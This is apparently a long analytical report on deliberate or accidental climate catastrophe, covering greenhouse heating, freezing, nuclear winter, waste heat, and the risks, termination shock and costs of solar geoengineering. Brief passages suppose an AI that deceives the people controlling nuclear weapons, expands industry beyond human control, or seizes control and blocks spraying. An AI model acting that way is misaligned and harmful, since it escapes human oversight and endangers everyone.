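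The climate scientist James Hansen wrote in 2009 that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands, would make a Venus-like fate "a dead certainty". He retreated from that position in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), where he and his colleagues reported simulations indicating that no plausible human-made greenhouse forcing could cause a full runaway greenhouse effect. They still thought that conceivable forcings could produce a milder version. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) describes a runaway as "likely unreachable" at today's level of sunlight.

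The moist greenhouse is harder to rule out. Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, ran a three-dimensional model of a planet covered entirely by ocean. With 770 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the planet's climate stayed fairly Earth-like. At 1,520, it shifted to a new stable state with an average surface temperature above 57°C. As the air's circulation weakened, high clouds that trap heat spread across the tropics and drove the change. When Popp and colleagues then reduced the carbon dioxide to 770 parts per million, the planet stayed hot.

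They acknowledge that the real Earth would need more than 1,520 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because their simulated planet started about 6°C warmer. Another version of the same model, set up to resemble the Earth, was stable at 4,480 parts per million and became unstable at 8,960. An older and simpler calculation cited by Goldblatt and Watson put the threshold above 10,000. The estimates differ partly because of how they treat clouds, which climate models represent poorly even at present temperatures.

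These studies express forcing as a carbon dioxide concentration, but other greenhouse gases could produce the same effect. At about 4 watts per square metre per doubling, 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide would add some 20 watts per square metre to pre-industrial levels, close to the 26 watts that would make the poles unlivable on the rough estimate above. Anyone able to make the poles unlivable might therefore also be able to tip the planet into a state that would persist without further intervention. Extinction by heating is physically possible, as RAND concluded, but it would require several times the forcing that industry has produced so far.

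Some of the heat might come from the Earth's own feedbacks. *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil, 2026) describes a simple model that settles about 10°C above today's temperature under very high emissions. Two processes push the model into this hotter state. Algae darken the ice on land so that it absorbs more sunlight, and vegetation that cannot adapt to the heat takes up less carbon. Kemp mentions another basic model, in which low cloud decks break up and add about 8°C.

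An attacker who set off such a change would need to cause only the first part of the warming. But Chavez and colleagues warn that their model is very simple. It averages the whole globe, so it cannot show whether the ice and forests of particular regions would behave this way.

Even a full runaway greenhouse effect would be slow by human standards. In *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023) triggered one in a three-dimensional climate model by increasing the sunlight. The surface took more than a hundred years to warm by about 80°C, because the planet absorbed at most about 25 watts per square metre more than it emitted. Everyone would die well before those hundred years were up, but not in the first few years.

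### Freezing the Earth

The feedback from melting ice also works in reverse. When the planet cools, ice spreads and reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet further. This is the ice-albedo feedback, albedo being the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. The climate can still stabilize after a moderate amount of this cooling. *Should we geoengineer larger ice caps?* (Haqq-Misra, 2015) describes stable states in which ice reaches as far as about 30° latitude, roughly that of Cairo or New Orleans, and the planet is up to 10°C colder than now.

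If the ice spreads any further, the feedback continues until the whole surface freezes. The average temperature then falls to at least 40°C below today's. Geological evidence suggests that this happened about 650 million years ago, and the ice probably melted only after volcanoes had released large amounts of carbon dioxide. Haqq-Misra thinks that far fewer people could live on such a planet, and that they would depend entirely on artificial structures and controlled food production, perhaps near the equator. So even a frozen Earth might not kill everybody, though it would destroy the present civilisation.

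In simulations by Hansen and colleagues, this instability occurs at a negative forcing of 10–20 watts per square metre, two to four times the top of RAND's range for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Somebody would also have to maintain that forcing until the ocean cooled, which would take far longer than the year or two of cooling after a large volcanic eruption. Sea ice can spread fairly quickly, but ice sheets on land take about 6,000 to 10,000 years to respond to natural changes in the Earth's orbit. Haqq-Misra, who was considering larger ice caps as a deliberate benefit, thought even a strong programme might have to run for a thousand years.

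### Nuclear winter

Nuclear war is the fastest known way for people to cool the whole planet. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where sunlight would warm it and lift it higher. No rain falls at that height, so the soot could darken the surface for years. In 2007, Alan Robock and two colleagues modelled a war that put 150 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their model, global temperatures fell by 7–8°C and were still about 4°C lower after a decade. The initial drop is larger than many estimates of the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate.

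That mass is of the same order as RAND's estimate for the gases needed to overheat the planet. But nobody would have to manufacture the soot, because the fuel is already in cities and the warheads already exist.

Most deaths would come from hunger, because short, cold and dark growing seasons would ruin harvests, including in countries far from the fighting. Kemp cites an estimate of more than five billion casualties from a full-scale war. That is several times the threshold for a global catastrophe, but perhaps three billion people would survive.

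Researchers dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan, starting with the fires themselves, and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and others replied that the simulated target had too little to burn to produce a firestorm. The result depends on how densely buildings are packed, how much of their contents burns and the weather, and no one can test it at full scale. The dispute is more about the size of the cooling than the mechanism, since large wildfires have already put smoke into the stratosphere.

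Nuclear winter would probably not freeze the Earth permanently. The forcing could temporarily exceed the 10–20 watts per square metre needed to freeze the planet, but the soot would fall out within about a decade, while the oceans still held a great deal of heat. An AI that started a nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe through cooling, but it would do so by obtaining nuclear weapons or deceiving the people who control them, and the means of manipulating the climate would be incidental.

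### How quickly dangerous heat could arrive

The oceans would delay the full effect of a heating attack by centuries, but they would delay the first several degrees of warming much less. If somebody could add 16 watts per square metre of forcing overnight, equal to about four doublings of carbon dioxide, the planet would eventually warm by about 12°C, assuming 0.76°C of warming for each watt per square metre.

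Popp and colleagues represented the upper ocean as a layer 50 metres deep, and the same depth will do here. Under each square metre of surface there are then 50 cubic metres of water, which take about 205 million joules to warm by 1°C. One watt delivers about 31.6 million joules in a year. The heat capacity of the layer is therefore

205 ÷ 31.6 ≈ 6.5 watt-years per degree.

If all 16 watts stayed in this layer, it would warm by about 2.5°C in the first year. Some of the heat escapes, however. A warmer surface radiates more to space and also passes heat down into the deep ocean. In the textbook case from the UN panel's chapter, the surface has warmed by 1.8°C when the forcing reaches 3.93 watts, which implies a combined loss of about 2.2 watts for each degree. The warming after *t* years is then roughly

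warming = (16 ÷ 2.2) × (1 − e^(−2.2*t* ÷ 6.5)).

People have already warmed the planet by about 1.4°C. Another 2.6°C would bring the total to 4°C, the level at which Vecellio and colleagues found 2.7 billion people exposed for at least a week a year. By the formula, that would take just over a year. A further 7°C, at which Sherwood and Huber expected the first unlivable areas, would take about ten years. After that, the surface could warm only as fast as the deep ocean did, so the remaining 5°C or so would take centuries.

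No one could add 16 watts of forcing overnight. If the forcing instead grew evenly over fifty years, the planet would reach 4°C above pre-industrial after about 21 years and warm by a further 7°C after about half a century. Surface warming would lag the forcing by only about three years. Most of the time to respond would therefore come from how long it takes to make and release the gases, and relatively little from the upper ocean delaying the warming. Land warms faster than the sea, so people might have somewhat less time than the global average suggests.

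### Waste heat from an expanding industry

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy use is now about 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, it comes to roughly 0.04 watts per square metre, a hundredth of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

Steady growth would make it important sooner than one might expect. The years needed for a hundredfold rise are

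*t* = ln(100) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate),

which gives about 155 years at 3% a year and 18 years at 30%. The table extends the same sum to the thresholds described above. The years are rounded, and the temperatures are those that the planet would eventually reach if energy use then stayed constant.

| Waste heat (watts per square metre) | What it corresponds to | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
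|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A doubling of carbon dioxide, or 3°C | 100 | 155 | 18 |
| 9 | First unlivable areas, at about 7°C | 230 | 185 | 21 |
| 16 | Unlivable areas where most people now live, at about 12°C | 400 | 205 | 23 |
| 45 | The gap to the runaway limit | 1,100 | 240 | 27 |

The last row shows how waste heat differs from greenhouse gases. According to Goldblatt and Watson, a runaway requires the Earth to take in more energy, which greenhouse gases do not provide. Nuclear power stations do, so industry could in principle cross a limit that greenhouse gases probably cannot, although the planet would be unlivable well before then.

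Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of halting advanced AI development, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with no concern for people could keep building factories and power plants until their heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

Their conclusion follows if growth continues at 30% a year for two decades, but that is a very strong assumption. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year over the past half-century. To sustain 30%, an AI would have to double its mines, factories and power plants every 2.6 years. Machines that build more machines might manage this, and the physics of heat doesn't rule it out. At ordinary growth rates, though, the problem is well over a century away, which would give people plenty of time to limit it if they were still in charge.

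Solar panels add much less heat than nuclear plants because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, though dark panels on bright ground add some. However, the available land limits how much power they can supply. If panels turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity and receive 200 watts per square metre on average, 2,000 terawatts would take about 50 million square kilometres, a third of the world's land. An AI that wanted much more power would need nuclear energy or power from space. If it also put its factories in space, their heat would never reach the Earth.

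Fossil fuels would cause harm earlier, mostly through carbon dioxide. Sherwood and Huber cite an estimate that burning all available reserves would double the carbon dioxide concentration 2.75 times by 2300. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C per doubling, this means about 8°C of warming, enough to create the first unlivable areas. But the fuel would then be gone, so the heating from fossil fuels is limited in a way that heating from nuclear energy, in practice, is not.

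An AI's interest in keeping its own equipment working would give people little protection from extreme heat, because many chips run at 70°C or more, while people begin to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C. Hot surroundings make computers and power plants less efficient and raise the cost of cooling them, but the Earth could become deadly to people while these problems were still minor. An AI that wanted to could offset some of the heat by reflecting sunlight.

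The ocean would not help much either. At 30% growth, the same 50-metre layer delays a warming of 7°C by about four years, from year 21 to year 25. Unlike long-lived gases, waste heat ends when the machines stop. If people could still switch the machines off, the surface would lose much of its extra warmth within several years, but Yudkowsky and Soares assume that they could not.

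## What climate models and volcanoes show about solar geoengineering gone wrong

The evidence on extreme heating comes almost entirely from physics and models, because nothing like it has happened in human history. Cooling is easier to study because large volcanoes have put reflective particles into the stratosphere several times in the past few centuries, and scientists use those eruptions to check their simulations of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). The simulations suggest that a badly run programme could ruin the climate of a whole region. Suddenly stopping a very large programme could do more harm, especially during another disaster.

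### Volcanoes as natural experiments

Explosive eruptions cool the planet by releasing sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into tiny droplets of acid in the stratosphere. Pinatubo is the best-measured case. *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, gives estimates ranging from 10 to 18 million tons for the gas Pinatubo released. By the middle of 1992, a year after the eruption, the planet's surface was 0.3–0.5°C cooler, and the cooling lasted a few years.

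Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in 1815. Sulphur in polar ice suggests it released roughly 60 million tons of sulphur dioxide, about four times as much as Pinatubo. The planet probably cooled by about half a degree, perhaps more. People in Europe and North America remembered 1816 as the year without a summer, when cold and rain ruined harvests and food prices soared. Famine was severe in places, but far less than a tenth of the world's population died.

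Four times the gas seems to have produced much less than four times the cooling. With more sulphur in the air, the droplets grow larger, so they reflect less light per ton and fall out sooner. In models, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) loses effectiveness in the same way, and the loss becomes important above about 10 to 20 million tons a year.

A single eruption is a poor guide to a programme that sprays every year, because the droplets are gone before the ocean has had time to respond fully. In the simple ocean calculation used above for heating, a forcing of −3 watts per square metre that fades with a lifetime of one year cools the surface by at most about 0.3°C. Keeping the same forcing in place would cool it by about 1.3°C after ten years and 2.3°C eventually.

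Decades of spraying would also produce a different pattern of cooling from an eruption. After an eruption, land cools much faster than the sea, and that contrast affects winds and rainfall. Scientists also cannot learn much from such a short pulse about how decades of spraying would affect El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world.

Eruptions are more useful for testing models. In 2019 Raikoke, a volcano north of Japan, put about 1.5 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and researchers compared satellite images of the first eight days with a simulation in a British climate model. Models generally reproduce the chemistry of such plumes fairly well. But the researchers had supplied the real winds, whereas a simulation of future SAI has to generate its own, so the particles end up in quite different places in different models.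 When researchers simulated the same injection of 20 million tons a year in five models, the forcing ranged from −0.8 to −2 watts per square metre. The evidence that SAI would cool the planet is therefore much better than the evidence on how much it would cool or whose rainfall would change.

### Cooling one side of the planet

Most studies of SAI assume that governments cooperate, spray in both hemispheres and continue for decades. Jim Haywood, a lead author of the review, told the University of Exeter that such a programme could ease many of the effects of climate change, but careless use could worsen regional changes.

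Stratospheric winds spread particles around a hemisphere within months but carry few of them across the equator unless the release point is close to it. A country that sprayed only at its own latitude would therefore mostly cool its own hemisphere.

The tropical rain belt is a band of heavy rain that lies towards the warmer hemisphere, so it moves north and south with the seasons and brings the monsoons. If only the Northern Hemisphere cools, the belt shifts south and the land along its northern edge dries out.

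In 2013 Haywood and colleagues simulated releasing 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year in the northern hemisphere alone, about a third of the amount released by Pinatubo. In the simulation, the rain belt's northern limit retreated by around 500 kilometres. Parts of Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Senegal, Chad and Sudan lost 60–100% of their plant productivity, which the Royal Society thinks would probably make them uninhabitable. These areas are part of the Sahel, where about 400 million people live. Eruptions in the northern hemisphere have been a leading cause of real droughts in the Sahel, which supports the model's finding.

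Intervening in other places would cause different damage. The table includes two cases of marine cloud brightening, which has a more local effect than SAI and can therefore disturb the weather more sharply.

| Where the cooling takes place | Main harm in simulations |
|---|---|
| Northern hemisphere only (SAI) | Drought in the Sahel, though fewer North Atlantic storms |
| Southern hemisphere only (SAI) | More North Atlantic storms |
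| Equator only (SAI) | Less rain near the equator, drier winters in southern Europe and wetter ones in the north |
| Clouds over the south-east Atlantic | Drying and dieback of the Amazon rainforest |
| Clouds over the south-east Pacific | A strong La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño |

CleanTechnica's *Royal Society Report Geoengineering Is a Really Bad Idea* (2025) lists the three SAI cases under the heading "Rogue Actors". The Royal Society refers more neutrally to "a single nation or other entity" acting in its own interest. A government that sprayed from its own territory to protect its people from heatwaves could cause a famine on another continent without wishing anyone harm.

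One-sided cooling would be a clumsy weapon. Tang and Kemp report that earlier studies thought states unlikely to use SAI this way, because its effects are uncertain and imprecise and states have better weapons. They add that it could still serve as a threat or support other operations. During the Vietnam War, American forces seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt North Vietnamese supply lines. Imprecision would also matter less to an attacker who wanted to hurt people indiscriminately.

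Even so, the victims would have some defences. They could largely restore the balance between the hemispheres by spraying a similar amount in the other one, and the Sahel fares much better in simulations with balanced spraying. If the original programme stopped, most of its particles would be gone within two years. But a famine can kill a great many people in that time, and governments might take even longer to agree on the cause.

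### Too much cooling

Although a country can achieve little by cutting its emissions alone, it can spray particles and cool everyone, including those who object. The economist Martin Weitzman called this problem free-driving.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose three countries of equal size want 0, 1 and 2 degrees of cooling, and that each can add cooling but not remove it. The third country sprays until the planet has cooled by 2 degrees, and the others can do nothing about it. If each country's loss is the square of the gap between what it wanted and what it got, the total is

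2² + 1² + 0² = 5,

compared with 1² + 0² + 1² = 2 if they had agreed on 1 degree.

In 2020 Abatayo and colleagues tested the theory of free-driving in a laboratory experiment. Players preferred different levels of geoengineering and earned more the closer the group came to their own. As the theory predicts, the groups did more geoengineering than was best for them as a whole. When players could also pay to cancel out one another's efforts, losses grew and payoffs became more unequal. The players had only small sums at stake and did not face the sanctions or military threats that a government would. The game is therefore better evidence that free-driving happens than of how far real countries would take it.

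Free-driving also has a natural limit, because even the keenest country stops once it has the climate it wants. An attacker who wanted to freeze the planet would not stop there, but would need a forcing of at least −10 watts per square metre. In the most responsive of the five models, 20 million tons a year produced −2 watts. Even if every further ton worked as well as the first, the attacker would need at least

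20 × (10 ÷ 2) = 100 million tons a year,

or nearly seven Pinatubos annually. The true figure would be higher because large droplets are less effective.

Lesser overcooling would be easier. The Royal Society estimates that 1°C of cooling would take 8–16 million tons a year, so 4°C would take at least 32–64 million tons, or two to four times what Pinatubo released, every year. A decade of that could severely damage harvests. But the attacker would have to keep the aircraft flying the whole time, and the cold would ease within a few years if someone stopped the flights. Heating from long-lived gases would persist long after their release stopped.

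### Four ways to add to a catastrophe

In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp argue that whether SAI is a global catastrophic risk depends on how much warming it masks and on the state of world politics, so it makes little sense to ask for a yes-or-no answer. They ask instead how SAI could contribute to a catastrophe, and identify four kinds of contribution.

Solar geoengineering would contribute directly to a catastrophe if its environmental damage were severe enough to cause one by itself. They found no such damage in the literature, though the effects on rainfall, vegetation and the ozone layer vary widely with the method. The later Royal Society review mostly supports this. It projects no significant fall in global crop production under SAI compared with a hotter world without it, because crops would suffer less heat and still benefit from the extra carbon dioxide. But that finding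 mainly concerns sensible programmes, and as a global average it doesn't rule out serious losses in regions such as the Sahel.

Tang and Kemp also warn against being too reassured by volcanoes. A solar geoengineering programme might use different particles, last far longer than an eruption's effects and act on ecosystems already strained by human activity. Researchers have mostly studied well-designed programmes, so the lack of a known catastrophic mechanism is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if they had seriously searched for one.

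SAI makes an interacting contribution when it sets off or worsens another disaster. Tang and Kemp thought the only disaster it could plausibly set off was a large war, perhaps a nuclear one, if countries disagreed over who controlled the climate. It could worsen several others. Spraying during a nuclear winter would deepen the cold at first, and heat would follow once the programme had collapsed. A big volcanic eruption would require the operators to cut back within weeks, and possibly to spray more in the opposite hemisphere, when the eruption might also have disrupted trade and politics. But the two cooling effects do not simply add up, and Tang and Kemp considered severe overcooling unlikely in that case.

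Systemic contributions are smaller strains that spread through connected systems. One ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and caused losses of about $6–10 billion. SAI might lower a staple crop's yield in one country, raise prices elsewhere and add to unrest in a third. It could also change where people catch malaria or cholera. Tang and Kemp thought most of these effects were modest, but they had little evidence. They found only four papers on SAI and health.

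The last kind is latent risk, the dormant danger of termination shock. This kind concerned Tang and Kemp most because SAI would make the likely effects of climate change milder but some unlikely ones much worse.

### How termination shock works

The longer greenhouse gases keep building up during a programme, the more particles its operators need to offset the warming. If they stop adding particles, about half are gone after eight months and nearly all within a few years. The surface then warms at a rate limited by how quickly the upper ocean heats up.

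The same ocean calculation can show how fast this would happen. Suppose a programme has long cancelled all the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, and so is holding off 3°C of eventual warming.

| Time since spraying stopped | Particles still in the air | Warming that has returned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59% | 0.06°C |
| 1 year | 35% | 0.2°C |
| 2 years | 13% | 0.6°C |
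| 5 years | Under 1% | 1.3°C |
| 10 years | Almost none | 1.7°C |

If solar geoengineering stopped, the planet would warm by 1.7°C in ten years, more than people have warmed it since industrialisation began. That is 58% of the warming the geoengineering had hidden, which agrees with the Royal Society's statement that at least half would reappear within the first decade.

Full climate models behave in much the same way. In one experiment, four models each ran three simulations of a programme that released 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year near the equator from 2020 and stopped abruptly in 2070. Temperatures on land and at sea quickly returned to where they would have been without the programme.

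The danger comes mostly from the speed of warming. Forests, coral reefs and farmers can cope with some changes if they come slowly. If a programme that masked only 0.4°C of warming ended suddenly, the world could warm faster than it has in recent decades. In 2018, Andy Parker and Peter Irvine, who study solar geoengineering, set a slightly higher threshold for a shock of 0.3°C of warming per decade, which corresponds to about 0.6°C of masked warming.

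Tang and Kemp consider a far larger case, in which 6°C of warming returns within decades. That would be around a hundred times faster than the warming during the Permian extinction, the worst in the fossil record. But 6°C is about twice the peak warming that the UN expects this century under current policies, so the comparison would apply only to a programme that was masking a very large amount of warming.

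### Double catastrophe or brief interruption?

Seth Baum and colleagues called the most worrying version of this danger a "double catastrophe". In it, a nuclear war or a pandemic kills many people and wrecks the economy, and the spraying stops because nobody can keep it going. The survivors then face rapid warming when they are least able to deal with it.

Parker and Irvine think the world could probably avoid this shock. Hardly any warming would return in the first several months after a halt, and resuming within that period would prevent the shock. Countries could keep spare aircraft and bases ready, and would have strong reason to use them because the warming would hurt them too. Parker and Irvine estimate that SAI would be so cheap that the G20 countries could afford to restart it even after losing 75% of their GDP.

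The physics supports their claim about the buffer. In the table, only 0.06°C of warming has returned after six months, although two-fifths of the particles have gone. The Royal Society likewise expects no strong effects from a gap of a few months to a year.

This makes sabotage much harder than it might seem. Tang and Kemp expect SAI to be a tempting target for hackers, especially if software or an AI system ran it, and point to the ransomware attack that shut an American fuel pipeline in May 2021. But the pipeline's owners paid about $5 million and reopened it. An attack that grounded the aircraft for three months would barely affect the climate. The attacker would have to keep every operator and backup out of action for years, while governments knew exactly what to repair. Tang and Kemp also think that protecting a programme against terrorists or natural disasters would be fairly straightforward.

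Tang and Kemp do not think the same holds for a true global catastrophe. A solar storm on the scale of the one in 1859 could cut power for months or years, and would damage the satellites and aircraft that SAI needs. After a nuclear war, governments would put food and shelter first, and might not trust one another enough to coordinate the spraying. Governments may also fail to act even when they can afford to. Tang and Kemp cite an estimate that another 3 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost $18–120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet production fell short.

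Time also counts against a large programme. It might have to run for many decades, and every decade is another chance for something to go badly wrong. One model that Tang and Kemp cite puts the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. If that were right, the chance of at least one such war in fifty years would be

1 − 0.991⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

This number may be far too high, and few numbers in this field are reliable. Estimates of the probability of a severe solar storm in the next decade or so range from 0.46% to 20.3%, a forty-fold difference, even though such storms have a historical record.

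The two sides are partly discussing different events. Parker and Irvine have the stronger argument when the interruption comes from strikes, hacking, a recession or a change of government, because somebody would still have the means and motive to resume. Baum's scenario needs a disaster that removes both for several years. Tang and Kemp accept that only the very greatest threats, combined with programmes that mask a lot of warming, would produce that scenario. An AI that had taken control and did not want the spraying to resume would also make the buffer useless, but by then it would hardly need termination shock to threaten people.

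The term "double catastrophe" also makes the order of events after a nuclear war sound clearer than it is. Soot could darken the sky for a decade, while the SAI particles would mostly be gone in two years. The returning warmth would counteract the cold for some of that time, and the worst heat would come when the soot cleared. Tang and Kemp found no study that had modelled the soot's cooling and the loss of SAI together.

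### Which harms could reach the two bars

Drought in the Sahel would be among the worst disasters in history if it drove out or starved even a fraction of the region's 400 million people. One-sided cooling could cause the 800 million deaths that define a global catastrophe only if the drought led to something larger, such as a war between nuclear powers.

Severe overcooling could plausibly cause a catastrophe through hunger. An attacker who kept up the equivalent of several Pinatubo eruptions a year would hurt harvests everywhere at once, though nobody has worked out how many people would die. The attacker would have to build or seize a geoengineering programme and run it in plain view.

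Termination shock can happen only if other people have built a programme and relied on it for a long time. If the programme masked several degrees of warming and nobody could restart it after it stopped, hundreds of millions of deaths are conceivable, because food production would have to adjust within a few years to changes that otherwise take generations. If a war or pandemic caused the halt, that might already be a global catastrophe, and the shock would make recovery harder.

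None of this comes close to causing extinction by itself. Stopping the spraying, however suddenly, would only bring back the warming that greenhouse gases would have caused anyway. If those gases were enough for 3°C or 4°C, the planet would end up about that much warmer, and it would take something like 20°C to leave no refuge. Extinction would require a first disaster that left very few survivors, followed by warming that killed them. Tang and Kemp think latent risks could push a collapse toward extinction, but they don't estimate the probability.

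No solar geoengineering programme exists today for an attacker to shut down, and termination shock would become possible only as one grew. If masking each degree of warming takes 8–16 million tons a year, releasing 5 million tons a year would mask about 0.3–0.6°C, which is roughly the smallest amount whose sudden loss researchers would call a termination shock. Expanding the programme to mask several degrees would take decades, and governments could reduce the danger at any point by cutting emissions or keeping the programme small.

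## Engineering and cost studies: who could change the climate

Someone would have to build a large solar geoengineering programme before anyone could misuse it. About ten countries could probably make the aircraft, which would take them around twenty years. Only the United States and China look powerful enough to continue if other governments strongly objected. Deliberately heating the climate would depend on a different industry, which would need roughly three centuries at its present rate to make the amount of gas in Vermeer's scenario.

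### Aircraft, airfields and crews

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) in the tropics requires carrying material to an altitude of about 20 kilometres. Airliners fly no higher than about 13 kilometres, and modified business jets reach about 16. Fighters can reach 18 kilometres only briefly, and the few research aircraft that cruise high enough carry only about a ton. Balloons, guns and rockets would work, but they would cost at least ten times as much per ton as a purpose-built aircraft.

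Engineers have therefore sketched new aircraft. One design weighs about as much as an ordinary airliner but has roughly twice the wing area and four engines instead of two, because the air at that height is thin. Each flight would last about five hours and release the equivalent of 50 tons of sulphur dioxide.

Josh Horton and Peter Irvine, in SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, estimate that cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 12 million tons a year. With this aircraft, that means

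12,000,000 ÷ 50 = 240,000 flights a year,

or about 660 a day. One aircraft could make some 630 flights a year, so the fleet would number about 380, with around 3,400 crew.

Finding the sulphur would be the easy part. Twelve million tons of sulphur dioxide contain 6 million tons of sulphur, and the world produces about 80 million tons of it a year, mostly as a by-product of oil and gas. Buying the sulphur would make up only a few per cent of the operating costs.

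Airfields are harder to arrange. To avoid shifting the tropical rain belt, operators would have to spray on both sides of the equator, and modellers often suggest latitudes of about 15° and 30° north and south. No country's mainland covers that range, so most operators would need bases abroad. They would need those bases for as long as there was warming to cancel, because the particles last only about two years, according to CSEi's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane*.

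These figures describe a programme that works as planned. State of the Planet (2025), Columbia University's climate news site, reports on a study by McNeill and her colleagues of what might go wrong in practice. The effects of SAI depend on the amount, altitude, place and season of each release, but most climate models are built as if operators could choose all of these freely. Some researchers hope to replace sulphur with solid particles, but these tend to clump and are hard to spread at the right size. McNeill's team concluded that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than people had realised.

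### What it would cost

The most useful cost estimate comes from *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020), by Wake Smith of Yale University. It is about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. Smith assumed that spraying would begin in 2035, using three successive generations of new aircraft. He estimated costs for three levels of greenhouse gas emissions and three temperature targets, which ranged from halving future warming to returning temperatures to their 2020 level. The total cost varied about tenfold across these cases, but the cost per degree hardly changed.

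The flight calculation gives a similar answer. A first fleet of the aircraft described above would cost about $1,400 per ton of sulphur dioxide, so 12 million tons would cost about $17 billion a year. This is only a weak check, because the two estimates share many assumptions. Both cover only direct costs, leaving out the satellites and research that a careful operator would want and any compensation for countries that lost rain.

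SRM360, an information service on solar geoengineering, compares three scales of release.

| Aim | Sulphur dioxide | Aircraft | Cost | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attract attention, with no effect on the climate | About 5 tons, once | One modified business jet | About $30 million | Possible today |
| Cool the planet by 0.1°C from the Arctic | About 2 million tons a year | Modified airliners | Billions of dollars a year | At least 10 years |
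| Cool the planet by 1°C | 10–12 million tons a year | Hundreds of new aircraft | Tens of billions of dollars a year | At least 20 years |

Releasing particles over the Arctic is easier because the stratosphere near the poles begins at about 7 kilometres, which existing aircraft can reach. But particles released there fall out sooner, so each ton cools the planet only about 60% as much. A much larger Arctic release would also shift the tropical rains.

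Smith concluded that a programme with a substantial effect would be far beyond the means of individuals, small states and rogue groups. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard University, November 2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

Someone with $200 billion could in theory pay $18 billion a year for eleven years, so cost alone may not rule out a billionaire. Finding a company willing to build the aircraft would be harder.

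### Why only two countries could act alone

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, asked which countries could run a large programme without much help and against strong opposition. They imagined a programme that would cover the whole planet, grow quickly, run without interruption and make the world 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise have been. They do not recommend this, but chose the case because some influential commentators are contemplating something similar. The programme would lower temperatures by about half a degree per decade, more than twice as fast as they are now rising.

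Only a few companies can design large airframes and engines for such heights. Horton and colleagues found them in ten countries: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. These firms, even the privately owned ones, depend on their governments for orders, money and political support, so they would be very unlikely to start such a project if their governments opposed it. This is the main obstacle for a billionaire.

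The need for airfields rules out fewer countries. Six of the ten already have access to suitable bases in both hemispheres. India may be close enough to the equator to manage without them, while Germany, Japan and Canada would have to negotiate access. The purpose of using both hemispheres is to protect tropical rainfall, so a hostile or careless government could ignore much of this requirement. The simulation in which the Sahel dried out used 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year in the northern hemisphere alone, which would take about 160 aircraft. The shortage of aircraft makers therefore protects against deliberate harm better than the shortage of bases does.

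The United States and China differ from the other eight in their power to resist pressure. In 2023, after adjusting for local prices, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion and America's about $27 trillion, with India third at $13 trillion. The United States spent $916 billion on defence and China $269 billion, while Russia, the next largest spender, spent $109 billion. Horton and colleagues regard this as a world of two superpowers, much like the Cold War.

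India illustrates the gap. If it began a programme that both superpowers opposed, China could stop supplying the ingredients that India's large drug industry relies on, with little harm to itself. India's armed forces depend on equipment and spare parts from Russia, which depends increasingly on China. Both superpowers could also launch cyberattacks on India's digital networks. Horton and colleagues think such pressure would almost certainly prevent India from going ahead.

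They expect a programme to happen if both superpowers support it and to fail if both oppose it, but think nobody can know the outcome in advance if the two disagree. A quarrel over the climate could make other disputes between two nuclear powers more dangerous, even if it did not cause a war by itself.

Three episodes from the Cold War broadly fit this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted research in Antarctica, which went ahead under a 1959 treaty, although three countries with territorial claims had resisted the wording. In 1963 the two superpowers and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the other nuclear powers eventually stopped such tests too. The superpowers disagreed over an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit as a reflector for military radio. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the experiment,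 but the Americans completed it in 1963 and nothing further happened.

However, the test ban does not support the argument as well as Horton and colleagues suggest. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and both apparently had American technical help when they moved their tests underground. So two middling powers defied the rule for 11 and 17 years, even though both superpowers backed it. A solar geoengineering programme that lasted that long could do a great deal of harm. It would be easier to stop than a bomb test, though, because it would need hundreds of aircraft flying every day from bases that everyone could find.

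The conclusion also depends on the world having two superpowers until at least 2050, and on nobody inventing a much easier way to lift the material. A smaller programme might not provoke the superpowers in the same way. Each of the ten countries could start one, and it could change what other governments would accept before it changed the temperature much.

In SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, Horton argues that a rational government, even a superpower's, probably would not want to act alone. The benefits of a cooler climate would arrive slowly and go to everyone, while the country that sprayed would immediately face sanctions, diplomatic isolation or even military strikes. He thinks the theory of free-driving leaves out these penalties.

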